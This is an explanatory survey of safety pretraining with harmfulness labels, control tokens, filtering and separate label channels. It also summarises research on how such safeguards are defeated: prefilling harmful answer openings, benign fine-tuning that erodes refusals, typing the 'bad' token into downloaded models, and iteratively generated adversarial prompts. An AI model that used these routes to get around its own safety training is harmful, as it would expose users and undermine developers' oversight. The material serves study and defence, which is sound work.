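# Conditional pretraining with harmfulness tags and safety-curated corpora

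## Background: pretraining, fine-tuning and labels for harmful text

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on labelled text, so that the model learns what text looks like given each label. For safety purposes, the labels mark text as harmful or harmless. The method is part of a wider effort to deal with abuse, dangerous instructions and similar material during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, or corpus, much of it from the web. In safety pretraining, researchers curate the whole corpus for safety by filtering out some documents, rewriting others, adding examples of refusals and tagging harmful passages. The usual alternative is to pretrain on mostly uncurated web text and correct the model's behaviour afterwards.

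### What pretraining rewards

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens which actually come next become more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training tries to lower, called the loss, is

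$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns. Take the sentence "The kettle is on the stove". If the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.5 after reading the first five words, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. If the model gives it only 0.01, the word adds 4.6.

This formula does not account for whether a text is true, kind or safe. A token in a threat counts as much as a token in an encyclopedia article, and a model lowers its loss by predicting both well. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used an OpenAI model to sort a million pages from each of three widely used web corpora, and estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in such corpora are toxic. A further 3.4% to 10.6% discuss harmful subjects without promoting them, as a news report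 on a riot does. If toxic pages are of average length, a trillion-token corpus with 2% toxic pages contains 20 billion tokens of toxic text.

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Asked how to pick a lock, it may answer or it may write more questions about locks, because web pages contain both patterns. It can also produce abusive text from a harmless prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five early models the openings of ordinary web sentences and had each model continue every opening 25 times. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings.

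### Post-training and the complaint against it

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss on a much smaller set of example dialogues, and usually counts only the tokens of the response. For safety, developers pair harmful requests with refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons instead: people choose the better of two responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$, its loss is

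$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the preferred response and less to the rejected one, relative to the copy.

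Post-training works on the requests it prepares a model for. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, while the post-trained chat version gave none. But Maini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that such methods "do not amount to unlearning", because they redirect the model's behaviour and leave what it learned in place.

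There is good evidence that fine-tuning makes only a shallow change. Qi and colleagues showed that chat models differ from their base versions mostly in the first few tokens of a response. Forcing the base Llama to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful responses to 2.1%. Chat models' share rose from near zero to over 50% when they were given the opening tokens of a harmful answer. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small older model. The components that promote toxic words barely changed, but the model learned to avoid activating them. Amplifying seven of the vectors that trigger these components restored the original level of toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account. Across four models, reduced activation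 of toxic components explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and the rest came from small shifts across very many other components. This changes the explanation of how DPO works, but gives no reason to think that it erased anything.

Shallow changes are also easy to lose. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, which a company might do to adapt a model to its own work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that one pass through a general instruction dataset raised the rate of harmful answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 0.3% to 16.1%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The largest increase comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct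 on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 6.2% to 75.4%.

The effect depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned, though. That last run updated every parameter and also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by nearly 14 points, so it damaged more than refusals. With LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them, the model fulfilled only 2.4% of harmful requests after the same 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that lower learning rates, which mean smaller adjustments at each step, also reduced the loss of safety in the model Qwen3-8B.

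One proposed explanation, from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), treats training as compressing several datasets at once. The paper derives that further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining corpora are much larger than post-training datasets, so the model should lose what it learned in post-training first. The derivation rests on strong simplifying assumptions, including that all the data follow a particular kind of statistical distribution. If it is roughly right, a safety signal spread through the pretraining corpus should last longer than the same signal in a small dataset at the end of training, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

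### Scoring and labelling harm

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores text for toxicity or harm. Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues treat this score as a probability and count text above 0.5 as toxic. "You people are vermin" might score 0.9 and "The train leaves at nine" 0.02. A toxic comment here is roughly one that is rude or disrespectful and likely to drive people out of a discussion. A politely worded recipe for nerve gas is not toxic in this narrow sense, so a classifier has to look for other things to catch it. Mendu and colleagues point out that filters can also make the opposite error, flagging an article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm".

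Scores can be added to the training text as labels. A control token is a special token placed before a passage to mark one of its properties. For example, a "bad" token might precede an insult and a "good" token a weather report. The model learns the probability of text given the label, so an operator who wants harmless text can begin the prompt with the "good" token. A harmfulness tag is instead placed within harmful text as a token to predict, so the model learns the probability of the label given the preceding text.

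To test the finished model, researchers mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that it fulfils:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses judged unsafe}}{\text{number of harmful requests}}$$

HEx-PHI, a common test set built by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, has 330 harmful requests. A model that fulfils 33 of them has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, and a lower rate is safer. Some papers use "ASR" only for deliberate attacks and "harmfulness rate" for plainly worded requests, but both are calculated the same way. The judge is usually another language model, which is a weakness because, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns, different judges can rate the same response differently. Studies also differ in their training settings, so ASRs can be compared fairly within one experiment but often not across papers.

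### Reading and shifting a model's activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept off these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

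where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights $-1$ and $1$ and a constant of zero. A text with activations (3, 1) would get a probability of 0.12 and a text with (1, 3) a probability of 0.88. Real probes do the same with many more numbers. Lee and colleagues trained one on the 1,024 activations in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using over half a million online comments that carried labels for toxicity, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

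Linear separability is how well a linear probe can tell two classes apart, here safe and harmful text. High separability shows that the information is present in a simple form. It does not show that the model uses the information when generating text, and a model can represent harm clearly without avoiding harmful output.

Activation steering uses the same weights to change what the model writes. During generation, the researcher shifts the model's activations along a chosen direction, for instance by replacing $h$ with $h - \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the toy example, a strength of 1 moves the activations from (1, 3) to (2, 2), and the probe's harmfulness score falls from 0.88 to 0.5. If the direction controls the output, the text also becomes less harmful. Yang and colleagues found that stronger steering against toxicity also made their models worse at predicting ordinary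 text.

### Two senses of "easier to elicit"

Advocates of early intervention often say that it makes good behaviour easier to elicit, which can mean two things. One is that good behaviour takes less effort to obtain, with fewer labels, fewer fine-tuning examples or less guidance when the model is used. The other is that the behaviour, once obtained, holds up better under pressure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, rank such pressure from easiest to hardest to resist: plain harmful requests, then manipulated prompts and responses whose first words the attacker has written, and finally further fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data.

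After 100 harmless examples had wrecked their models' refusals, Guo and colleagues restored them completely with 10 safety examples. Refusal in those models therefore took very little data to obtain or destroy. A control token could have the same defect, producing harmless text on demand but offering no protection against a user who leaves it out or swaps it for its opposite.

### The positions and the questions

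Researchers disagree about what to do with harmful text in a corpus. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, keep it and label it with control tokens, so that the model can learn from it without imitating it later. Maini and colleagues use a language model to rewrite much of it, keeping the information and explaining the harm, and they add refusals and moral lessons. Li and colleagues insert a short verdict of safe or unsafe after each stretch of text and train the model to predict it. Some developers remove harmful documents, because they expect a model to struggle to reproduce what it has never read. Others would leave the harmful text in, unlabelled, and steer the model afterwards, because they think a model needs to have seen harm to form a clear internal concept of it.

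Whether to use harmfulness labels and curated corpora in pretraining depends partly on whether they make safe and harmful text more linearly separable in a model's activations than ordinary pretraining does. It also depends on whether they make harmless behaviour easier to obtain, and harder to undo, than fine-tuning alone does.

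## Keeping harmful text and labelling it with control tokens

A model can learn vocabulary, facts and patterns of argument from an abusive forum thread as well as from an encyclopedia. Developers use control tokens to keep that benefit while avoiding abusive output.

Korbak and colleagues defend this approach mainly by citing the drawbacks of the alternatives. Large models are hard to correct after training because they tend to retain their training data, and this tendency grows with size. Filtering out harmful text beforehand discards data that is already scarce. It also makes the corpus less varied, which can leave a model less robust and more biased.

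Strict filters are wasteful. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) scored the documents of C4, a large web corpus, with Perspective API and removed those above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left only 22%. About four fifths of what the strictest filter removed scored 0.2 or less, which means the classifier rated it as probably harmless. A developer who labels text instead of removing it can set an equally strict cutoff and keep all the documents.

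Another argument for keeping harmful text is that a model should know what harm looks like. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about Korbak and colleagues' paper, proposes tagging deceitful passages throughout the corpus. The model would learn in detail what deceit is. An operator could then forbid the tag, and could also monitor its probability, which would rise when a conversation was drifting towards deceit. Other tags, such as one for sexual content, could be allowed in some products and forbidden in others. The post acknowledges that someone would have to list the kinds of bad behaviour in advance and build a classifier for each. Experiments so far have used much simpler labels.

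### Labels for the source of a text

The first large model of this kind had labels that were not about harm at all. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, and put a code for the source in front of each stretch of 256 or 512 tokens. Wikipedia articles had one code, Amazon reviews had another, and forums on the website Reddit had codes such as "Horror" and "Legal". The loss is the ordinary one, with the code $c$ added to what the model has already read:

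$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c)$$

After training, the same opening words led to different text depending on the code. "A knife" continued as a stabbing under "Horror" and as a satisfied customer's comment under "Reviews". Users could also combine codes. "Reviews" with a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case, and with a rating of 5.0 it produced praise for a hair product. These ratings worked much as harm labels would later, in that the model learned from both angry and happy reviews and a user could ask for either kind.

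Keskar and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to find the source $c$ that best fits a given text $x$. If all sources are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes $p(c \mid x)$ proportional to $p(x \mid c)$. For a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, the best fit was a legal advice forum. They warn that such results only describe correlations, because the model does not evaluate whether a statement is true or right.

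A document's source can still indicate how harmful its text is likely to be. Wikipedia contains little abuse, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that starting generation with Wikipedia's web address makes the output less toxic. But the source is only a rough indicator, since most websites contain both harmful and harmless text.

Gehman and colleagues took a pretrained GPT-2 and trained it further on about 150,000 documents, with a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token in front of a random sample of them. This reduced toxicity less than further training on non-toxic documents alone. However, they introduced the labels only after pretraining, and used very little data compared with GPT-2's original training set.

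### Toxicity scores and instructions: MEDA and INST

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used toxicity labels from the start of pretraining. They cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each with Perspective API, and put a label in ordinary text before some of them. Their MEDA format uses a number as the label, with "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before clean ones. Their INST format uses a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post" or an instruction to complete the text in a toxic manner.

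Samples that scored 0.5 or more counted as toxic and made up 4.14% of the corpus. The share was 18% in a collection of books and 11% in a collection of stories, but under 1% in Wikipedia and scientific papers, so a filter would remove fiction far more often than reference works. Samples below 0.1 counted as non-toxic, and everything in between stayed unlabelled. To give the models practice on plain text, Prabhumoye and colleagues also withheld the label from a tenth of the toxic samples and from some of the non-toxic ones (half for MEDA and a tenth for INST). In total, about 79% of samples had no label under MEDA and 65% under INST.

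They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 96 or 150 million samples (roughly 190 to 300 billion tokens). They then ran Gehman and colleagues' test with about 100,000 openings and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations of an opening was toxic. With standard pretraining, this happened for 35% to 37% of the openings. When every opening began with the non-toxic label, MEDA cut the rate by 54% on average and INST cut it by 61%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST cut it by 69.5%.

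Most of this gain depended on having the label in the prompt. Without it, MEDA reduced the rate by about 11% and INST by about 8%. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones, which is a form of filtering, reduced it by 17% and needed no label. Models pretrained with labels therefore behaved much like an ordinary model unless the prompt included the label.

INST may have outperformed MEDA mainly because it labelled 90% of the non-toxic samples and MEDA only 50%. When Prabhumoye and colleagues raised MEDA's share to 90% in their smallest setup, its toxicity reduction rose from 49.8% to 59.9%, about the same as INST's 59.3%. Lowering INST's share to 11% cut its reduction to 36.8%. How many samples are labelled seems to matter more than whether the label is a number or a sentence. Using each sample's exact score instead of the two fixed values made MEDA much less effective.

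The labels did not noticeably harm general ability. Average accuracy on five language benchmarks stayed within 1.4% of the standard models'. The results give little support to Prabhumoye and colleagues' expectation that labelled models would recognise offensive text better than filtered models, which see less of it. The smaller models scored between about 50 and 57 on the test of this ability, where guessing would score 50, so the differences among them mean little. At 8.3 billion parameters, the standard model scored 54.7 and the INST model 61.7. The filtered model scored 61.0, even though it had read no sample with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

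### One label per sentence

A 2,000-token sample may contain a single insult among pages of harmless text, and one label for all of it gives the model no clue about where the harm is. Korbak and colleagues labelled smaller units, and found that this worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. For toxicity, their method has six steps:

1. Split each document into sentences.
2. Score each sentence with Detoxify, a freely available classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic.
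3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. Put a "good" token before the sentence if it is below the threshold, and a "bad" token if it is above.
5. Train the model on the labelled text in the usual way.
6. To generate text, start with the "good" token and set the probability of both tokens to zero from then on, so that neither appears in the output.

Take a short match report: "The game ended 2–2. The away fans are scum. The replay is on Sunday." Detoxify might score these sentences 0.0003, 0.95 and 0.0002. During training, the model would read the "good" token and the first sentence, then the "bad" token and the insult, then "good" again and the last sentence. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $c_i$ its label, the loss is

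$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log p_\theta(c_i \mid \text{earlier text}) + \log p_\theta(s_i \mid \text{earlier text}, c_i) \Big]$$

The second term is CTRL's loss, applied sentence by sentence. The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be harmful, so after a hostile opening the model might write a "bad" token and follow it with an insult. The last step of the method prevents this by blocking both tokens, but it also leaves later sentences without their own labels, so the first "good" token has to influence all of them. For computer code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted these tokens afterwards.

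The threshold was very strict, with a sentence counting as good only if Detoxify gave it less than about a 0.06% probability of being toxic. Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability, perhaps because it kept the model used to text without tokens. Google left much more text unlabelled when it trained PaLM 2, a large model released in 2023, using control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues describe the results for toxicity as good.

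A new label or threshold requires a new pretraining run. A reader commenting on the online summary of the paper by Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers could limit these runs by testing their labels with fine-tuning first, and pretraining with them only once they work well.

### Other ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods that use a classifier's scores. All four start from a reward $R(s)$ for each sentence. For toxicity, the reward is the negative of Detoxify's toxicity probability, so it is 0 for a harmless sentence and −1 for one that is certainly toxic.

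Filtering drops every document whose average reward is below a threshold and trains on the rest with the ordinary loss. It repeats these documents to keep the amount of training equal.

Unlikelihood training keeps the harmful sentences but pushes the model away from them. Each token $x$ in a bad sentence adds this to the loss:

$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x \mid \text{earlier text})\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the loss falls as the bad sentence becomes less likely. With $\alpha = 1$, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. One drawback is that the penalty applies to every word in the sentence, including "the" and "are" in "The away fans are scum".

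Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's ordinary loss by $\exp(R(s)/\beta)$, where $R(s)$ is the sentence's reward and $\beta$ controls how much the reward matters. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. A harmless sentence then has a weight of 1 and one that is certainly toxic has a weight of 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate toxic sentences.

Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward with the difference between the reward and the model's own running prediction of it. Suppose the model predicts a reward of −0.9 partway through a hostile thread. A harmless sentence then gets a weight of $\exp(0.9)$, or about 2.5, and a certainly toxic one gets $\exp(-0.1)$, or about 0.9. The method therefore strongly encourages unexpected politeness but barely discourages abuse that the model predicted.

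### What happens when the classifier misses something

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains conditional training with Bayes' rule. If a model learns the labelled corpus perfectly, then after a "good" token it produces each text $x$ in proportion to how common that text is and how likely the classifier is to label it good:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

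The output can therefore only be as clean as the text that the classifier accepts. Suppose that 2% of sentences are toxic, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean sentences. Among 10,000 sentences, 200 are toxic, and the classifier misses 20 of these. Of the 9,800 clean sentences, it flags 98 and accepts 9,702. The share of toxic sentences among those labelled good is then

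$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{20}{20 + 9{,}702} \approx 0.2\%$$

This is a tenth of the share in the corpus as a whole, but a better-trained model would only reproduce the 0.2% more faithfully. To lower it, a developer needs a classifier that misses fewer toxic sentences. If the classifier caught 99% of them, the share would fall to about 0.02%. False alarms matter far less. If the classifier flagged 10% of clean sentences instead of 1%, the share of toxic ones among the rest would hardly change, at 0.23%.

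This asymmetry makes a strict threshold attractive. Filtering removes some useful text with each false alarm, whereas with labelling the model still trains on that text, preceded by a "bad" token. In the example, 98 of the 278 sentences labelled bad would be clean. However, harmless text of the kind the classifier tends to flag becomes rarer in the model's output.

Korbak sees another advantage in conditional training: it keeps the model close to the distribution of human-written text, which should make its behaviour easier to understand. A model trained simply to maximise a reward may find strange ways to score well, and developers can never be sure that the reward captures what people want. Korbak also regards pretraining with labels as one layer among several, with fine-tuning and other methods applied on top.

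### Results on small models

Korbak and colleagues tested all these methods on models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They trained each model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Besides toxicity, they tried to reduce leaks of personal data (such as names, email addresses and phone numbers) and violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. They used automatic tools to count the leaks and PEP8 violations per character.

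To measure unwanted output, they had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaged the toxicity scores. The average was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower and still falling when training ended. The true improvement could be smaller, because Detoxify both labelled the training data and graded the output. It would probably miss the same kinds of toxic text in the output that it missed in the corpus, so a test like this would not detect the 0.2% in the example above.

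Korbak and colleagues measured general ability partly by how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a much larger model. On toxicity, conditional training beat all four alternatives on both this measure and the toxicity score. On personal data and code, no alternative beat it on both measures. Filtering was the strongest alternative and produced code with fewer style violations than conditional training, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on personal data and code. The two regression methods reduced unwanted output only slightly, as expected from their mild weights. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for personal data or code.

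They also took the models from the toxicity and personal data experiments and fine-tuned them on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. This shows how much useful knowledge a model has learned from its corpus, regardless of what it writes by default.

| Method | Treatment of a harmful sentence | GLUE score, toxicity models | GLUE score, personal data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Imitates it | 72.1 | 72.1 |
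| Conditional training | Learns it after a "bad" token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Drops the document if its average reward is too low | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Makes its words less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it is worse than predicted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of standard pretraining on both tasks. Filtering was also within a point on the personal data task and was 1.1 points behind on toxicity, so the table does not show that filtering hurt these models much. The clearest losses are in the toxicity models trained with the regression methods. A model with no pretraining scores 53.4, so reward-weighted regression kept only a small part of the benefit of pretraining.

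Conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, standard pretraining clearly beat most of the other methods. Only filtering matched it, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better on HumanEval than filtering or either regression method. In the toxicity and personal data experiments, conditionally trained models also produced somewhat less varied text than standard models.

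The same labels worked less well when Korbak and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning. The models were too small to give competent help with anything dangerous, so the experiments concern rude remarks, leaked personal details and untidy code. They don't show whether a "good" token would stop a capable model from politely explaining how to make a weapon. Detoxify would probably label such an explanation as good.

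### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues also tested how the models respond to prompts that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote to provoke bad output. In each round, they gave every new prompt the average score of 512 responses to it. They then picked four prompts, favouring the most effective, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 more. They ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model.

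After ten rounds, conditional training still produced up to ten times less unwanted output than standard pretraining on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. But for every method, unwanted output kept rising from round to round and had not clearly levelled off by the tenth.

Results for the most effective single prompts were more mixed than the averages. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the standard model led to responses with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal data, the conditional model did worse. A list of five email addresses led it to a score of 0.058, while the highest score any prompt drew from the standard model was 0.036.

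Bayes' rule may explain why prompts can overcome a label. In the earlier example, the "good" label divides the odds of a toxic sentence by about ten. Without a prompt, this lowers the probability from 2% to 0.2%. If a hostile prompt makes a toxic reply 50% likely, the label lowers that to 9%, and if the prompt makes it 90% likely, the label lowers that to 48%. This assumes that the classifier misses toxic sentences as often in hostile contexts as in others, which may not be true.

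The token's position may make things worse. In these tests, the "good" token came before the adversarial prompt, so abuse or a string of email addresses directly followed a label that should rarely have preceded such text in training. The model may then give the label less weight, as if the classifier had applied it by mistake.

A user who can write the labels can get toxic text without a clever prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label makes a model produce toxic text on request, and anyone could type it because their labels are ordinary words. Special tokens are easier to guard because a company that runs a model on its own servers can remove them from users' messages and always insert the "good" token itself. The company loses that control if it publishes the model, because anyone who downloads a copy can begin a prompt with the "bad" token instead.

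## Feeding the labels through a separate channel

A control token sits in the same stream of text as the user's words. A company can strip typed labels out of a message, but the ordinary sentences that remain also affect what kind of text the model predicts next. A newer design takes the labels out of the text and feeds them into the model through a separate channel.

### How context outweighs a label

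Suppose a corpus has only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source $f$ from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction of the next token as a sum over the possible sources:

$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f P(\text{token} \mid \text{text}, f)\; P(f \mid \text{text})$$

The first factor is the probability of the token if the text comes from source $f$. The second is the probability of that source given the text so far. Suppose "lol" has a probability of 0.01 on Reddit and 0.0001 on Wikipedia. After a formal opening that makes Wikipedia 99% likely, the model gives "lol" a probability of about 0.0002. If someone instead types a few chatty sentences that make Reddit 99% likely, only the second factor changes, but the probability of "lol" rises to 0.0099, about 50 times higher.

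The same sum applies if the two kinds of text are harmful and harmless. A "good" token is only one piece of context, so later sentences can outweigh it. If the model instead receives the label $f$ as a fixed input, it predicts $P(\text{token} \mid \text{text}, f)$ and the second factor disappears. The prompt can still influence the output through the first factor, since a Wikipedia article can quote Reddit.

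### Metadata conditioning

The closest forerunners of this design labeled documents by source or topic, but still placed the labels in the text. MeCo, the method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, puts the web domain in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining and uses plain text for the last 10%. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to use the label but not to write it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. The plain-text phase was essential, because a model that saw labels throughout did much worse than the standard model when tested without them.

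The researchers also repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. Starting each text with Wikipedia's domain made the standard model's output less toxic, but it reduced the toxicity of MeCo's output more. The labels therefore still had an effect after 16 billion tokens of unlabelled training. The test did not include adversarial prompts.

Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well on the benchmarks, so a label can be an arbitrary code as long as it groups similar documents.

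Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's benchmark gains, although full web addresses did speed up training in their own setup. Labels for topic and format did not, but they were the most effective for steering. The researchers also found a way to strengthen a label during generation. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If $z_0$ are the logits without the label and $z_c$ the logits with it, they generated text from

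$$z = z_0 + \gamma\,(z_c - z_0)$$

where $\gamma = 1$ applies the label normally and a larger value exaggerates its effect. With a label for fashion blogs and $\gamma = 2$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". A strong enough label can override the context, but the result may be nonsense.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later found that quality and topic labels do speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. They also trained classifiers to recover a text's author, topic and quality from the models' activations. The classifiers did worst on the standard model in all three tasks, but they were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and none of the labels concerned harm.

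### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

Since every new label requires a new pretraining run, Castillo and colleagues wanted a set of labels broad enough to describe almost any passage. They took the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at each token. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as loans or electrical circuits.

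Their autoencoder, built for Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, had 65,536 features. An OpenAI model reviewed the features, and 16,261 passed both this review and a check on how often they were active. The researchers inspected 150 features themselves and agreed with about 80% of the model's verdicts. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the corpus. This left 844 units, which serve as the labels.

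To label the corpus, they cut documents into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately. A unit counted as active if any of its features was active anywhere in the segment. Each segment received between 1 and 48 positive labels, for the units most active relative to their usual range, and up to 48 negative labels, for inactive units. A passage about mortgages might have "loans" as a positive label and "cooking" as a negative one.

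### A channel that the text cannot change

The main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters split between an encoder, which processes the labels, and a decoder, which processes and generates the text. Each decoder layer can use the encoder's output activations through a mechanism called cross-attention. The decoder sends nothing back to the encoder, so the text cannot change how the encoder represents a given set of labels.

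Training minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{labels}}$$

Training uses two objectives. The first is the usual next-token loss, with the labels as an extra input. The second trains the decoder to predict which units will be active in the next segment. The model needs these predictions because text it has not yet written has no labels. When nobody is steering it, the model uses its own predictions as labels for the next segment. An operator can blend in labels for a chosen concept, which replace the predictions at full strength.

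The original weakness returns when the model predicts the labels itself, because its predictions depend on the text so far. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the predicted labels, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals. They ran their attacks on Mancelle-3B with steering at full strength, so the results do not show how well the model resists manipulation when it predicts the labels.

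The decoder also has little reason to use the labels if the preceding text already reveals what comes next. The most that labels can reduce the loss on a segment is their mutual information with it:

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

Here $C$ is the context, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its labels. $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the segment, which is also the lowest average loss any model could reach. If two continuations are equally likely and the labels reveal which one follows, the labels lower this loss by 0.69. If the context already makes one continuation 99% likely, they lower it by only 0.06.

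To make the labels more useful, the researchers cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations, so a recipe might be followed by a passage about mortgages. At these cuts, the negative labels marked the units that the original continuation would have activated most strongly relative to the new one. In a smaller model, this splicing increased the effect of full-strength steering by about 12% without affecting fluency.

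After pretraining, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Mancelle-3B on ordinary dialogues and on about 361,000 replies that another model had written around randomly assigned concepts.

### Steering under attack

The tests used AxBench, a benchmark of concepts such as rental services or database operations. The model answers everyday instructions unrelated to the concept, and a judge model scores how clearly the concept appears in each reply, from 0 to 2. The judge scores fluency and instruction-following separately. The operator can derive a concept's labels from example texts or a one-sentence description.

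Without any attack, Mancelle-3B scored 1.31 with labels from examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 1.19 and SmolLM3-3B scored 1.21 when the prompt asked for the concept. These differences are within the margin of error, and the two prompted models wrote better replies. Both were pretrained on over 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for Mancelle-3B.

Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, is closer to Mancelle-3B in size and amount of pretraining. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it on the same concept-based replies. One received the concept as an instruction in the prompt, and the other as a list of attributes with levels. The instruction version scored 1.61, the highest of any model in the comparison.

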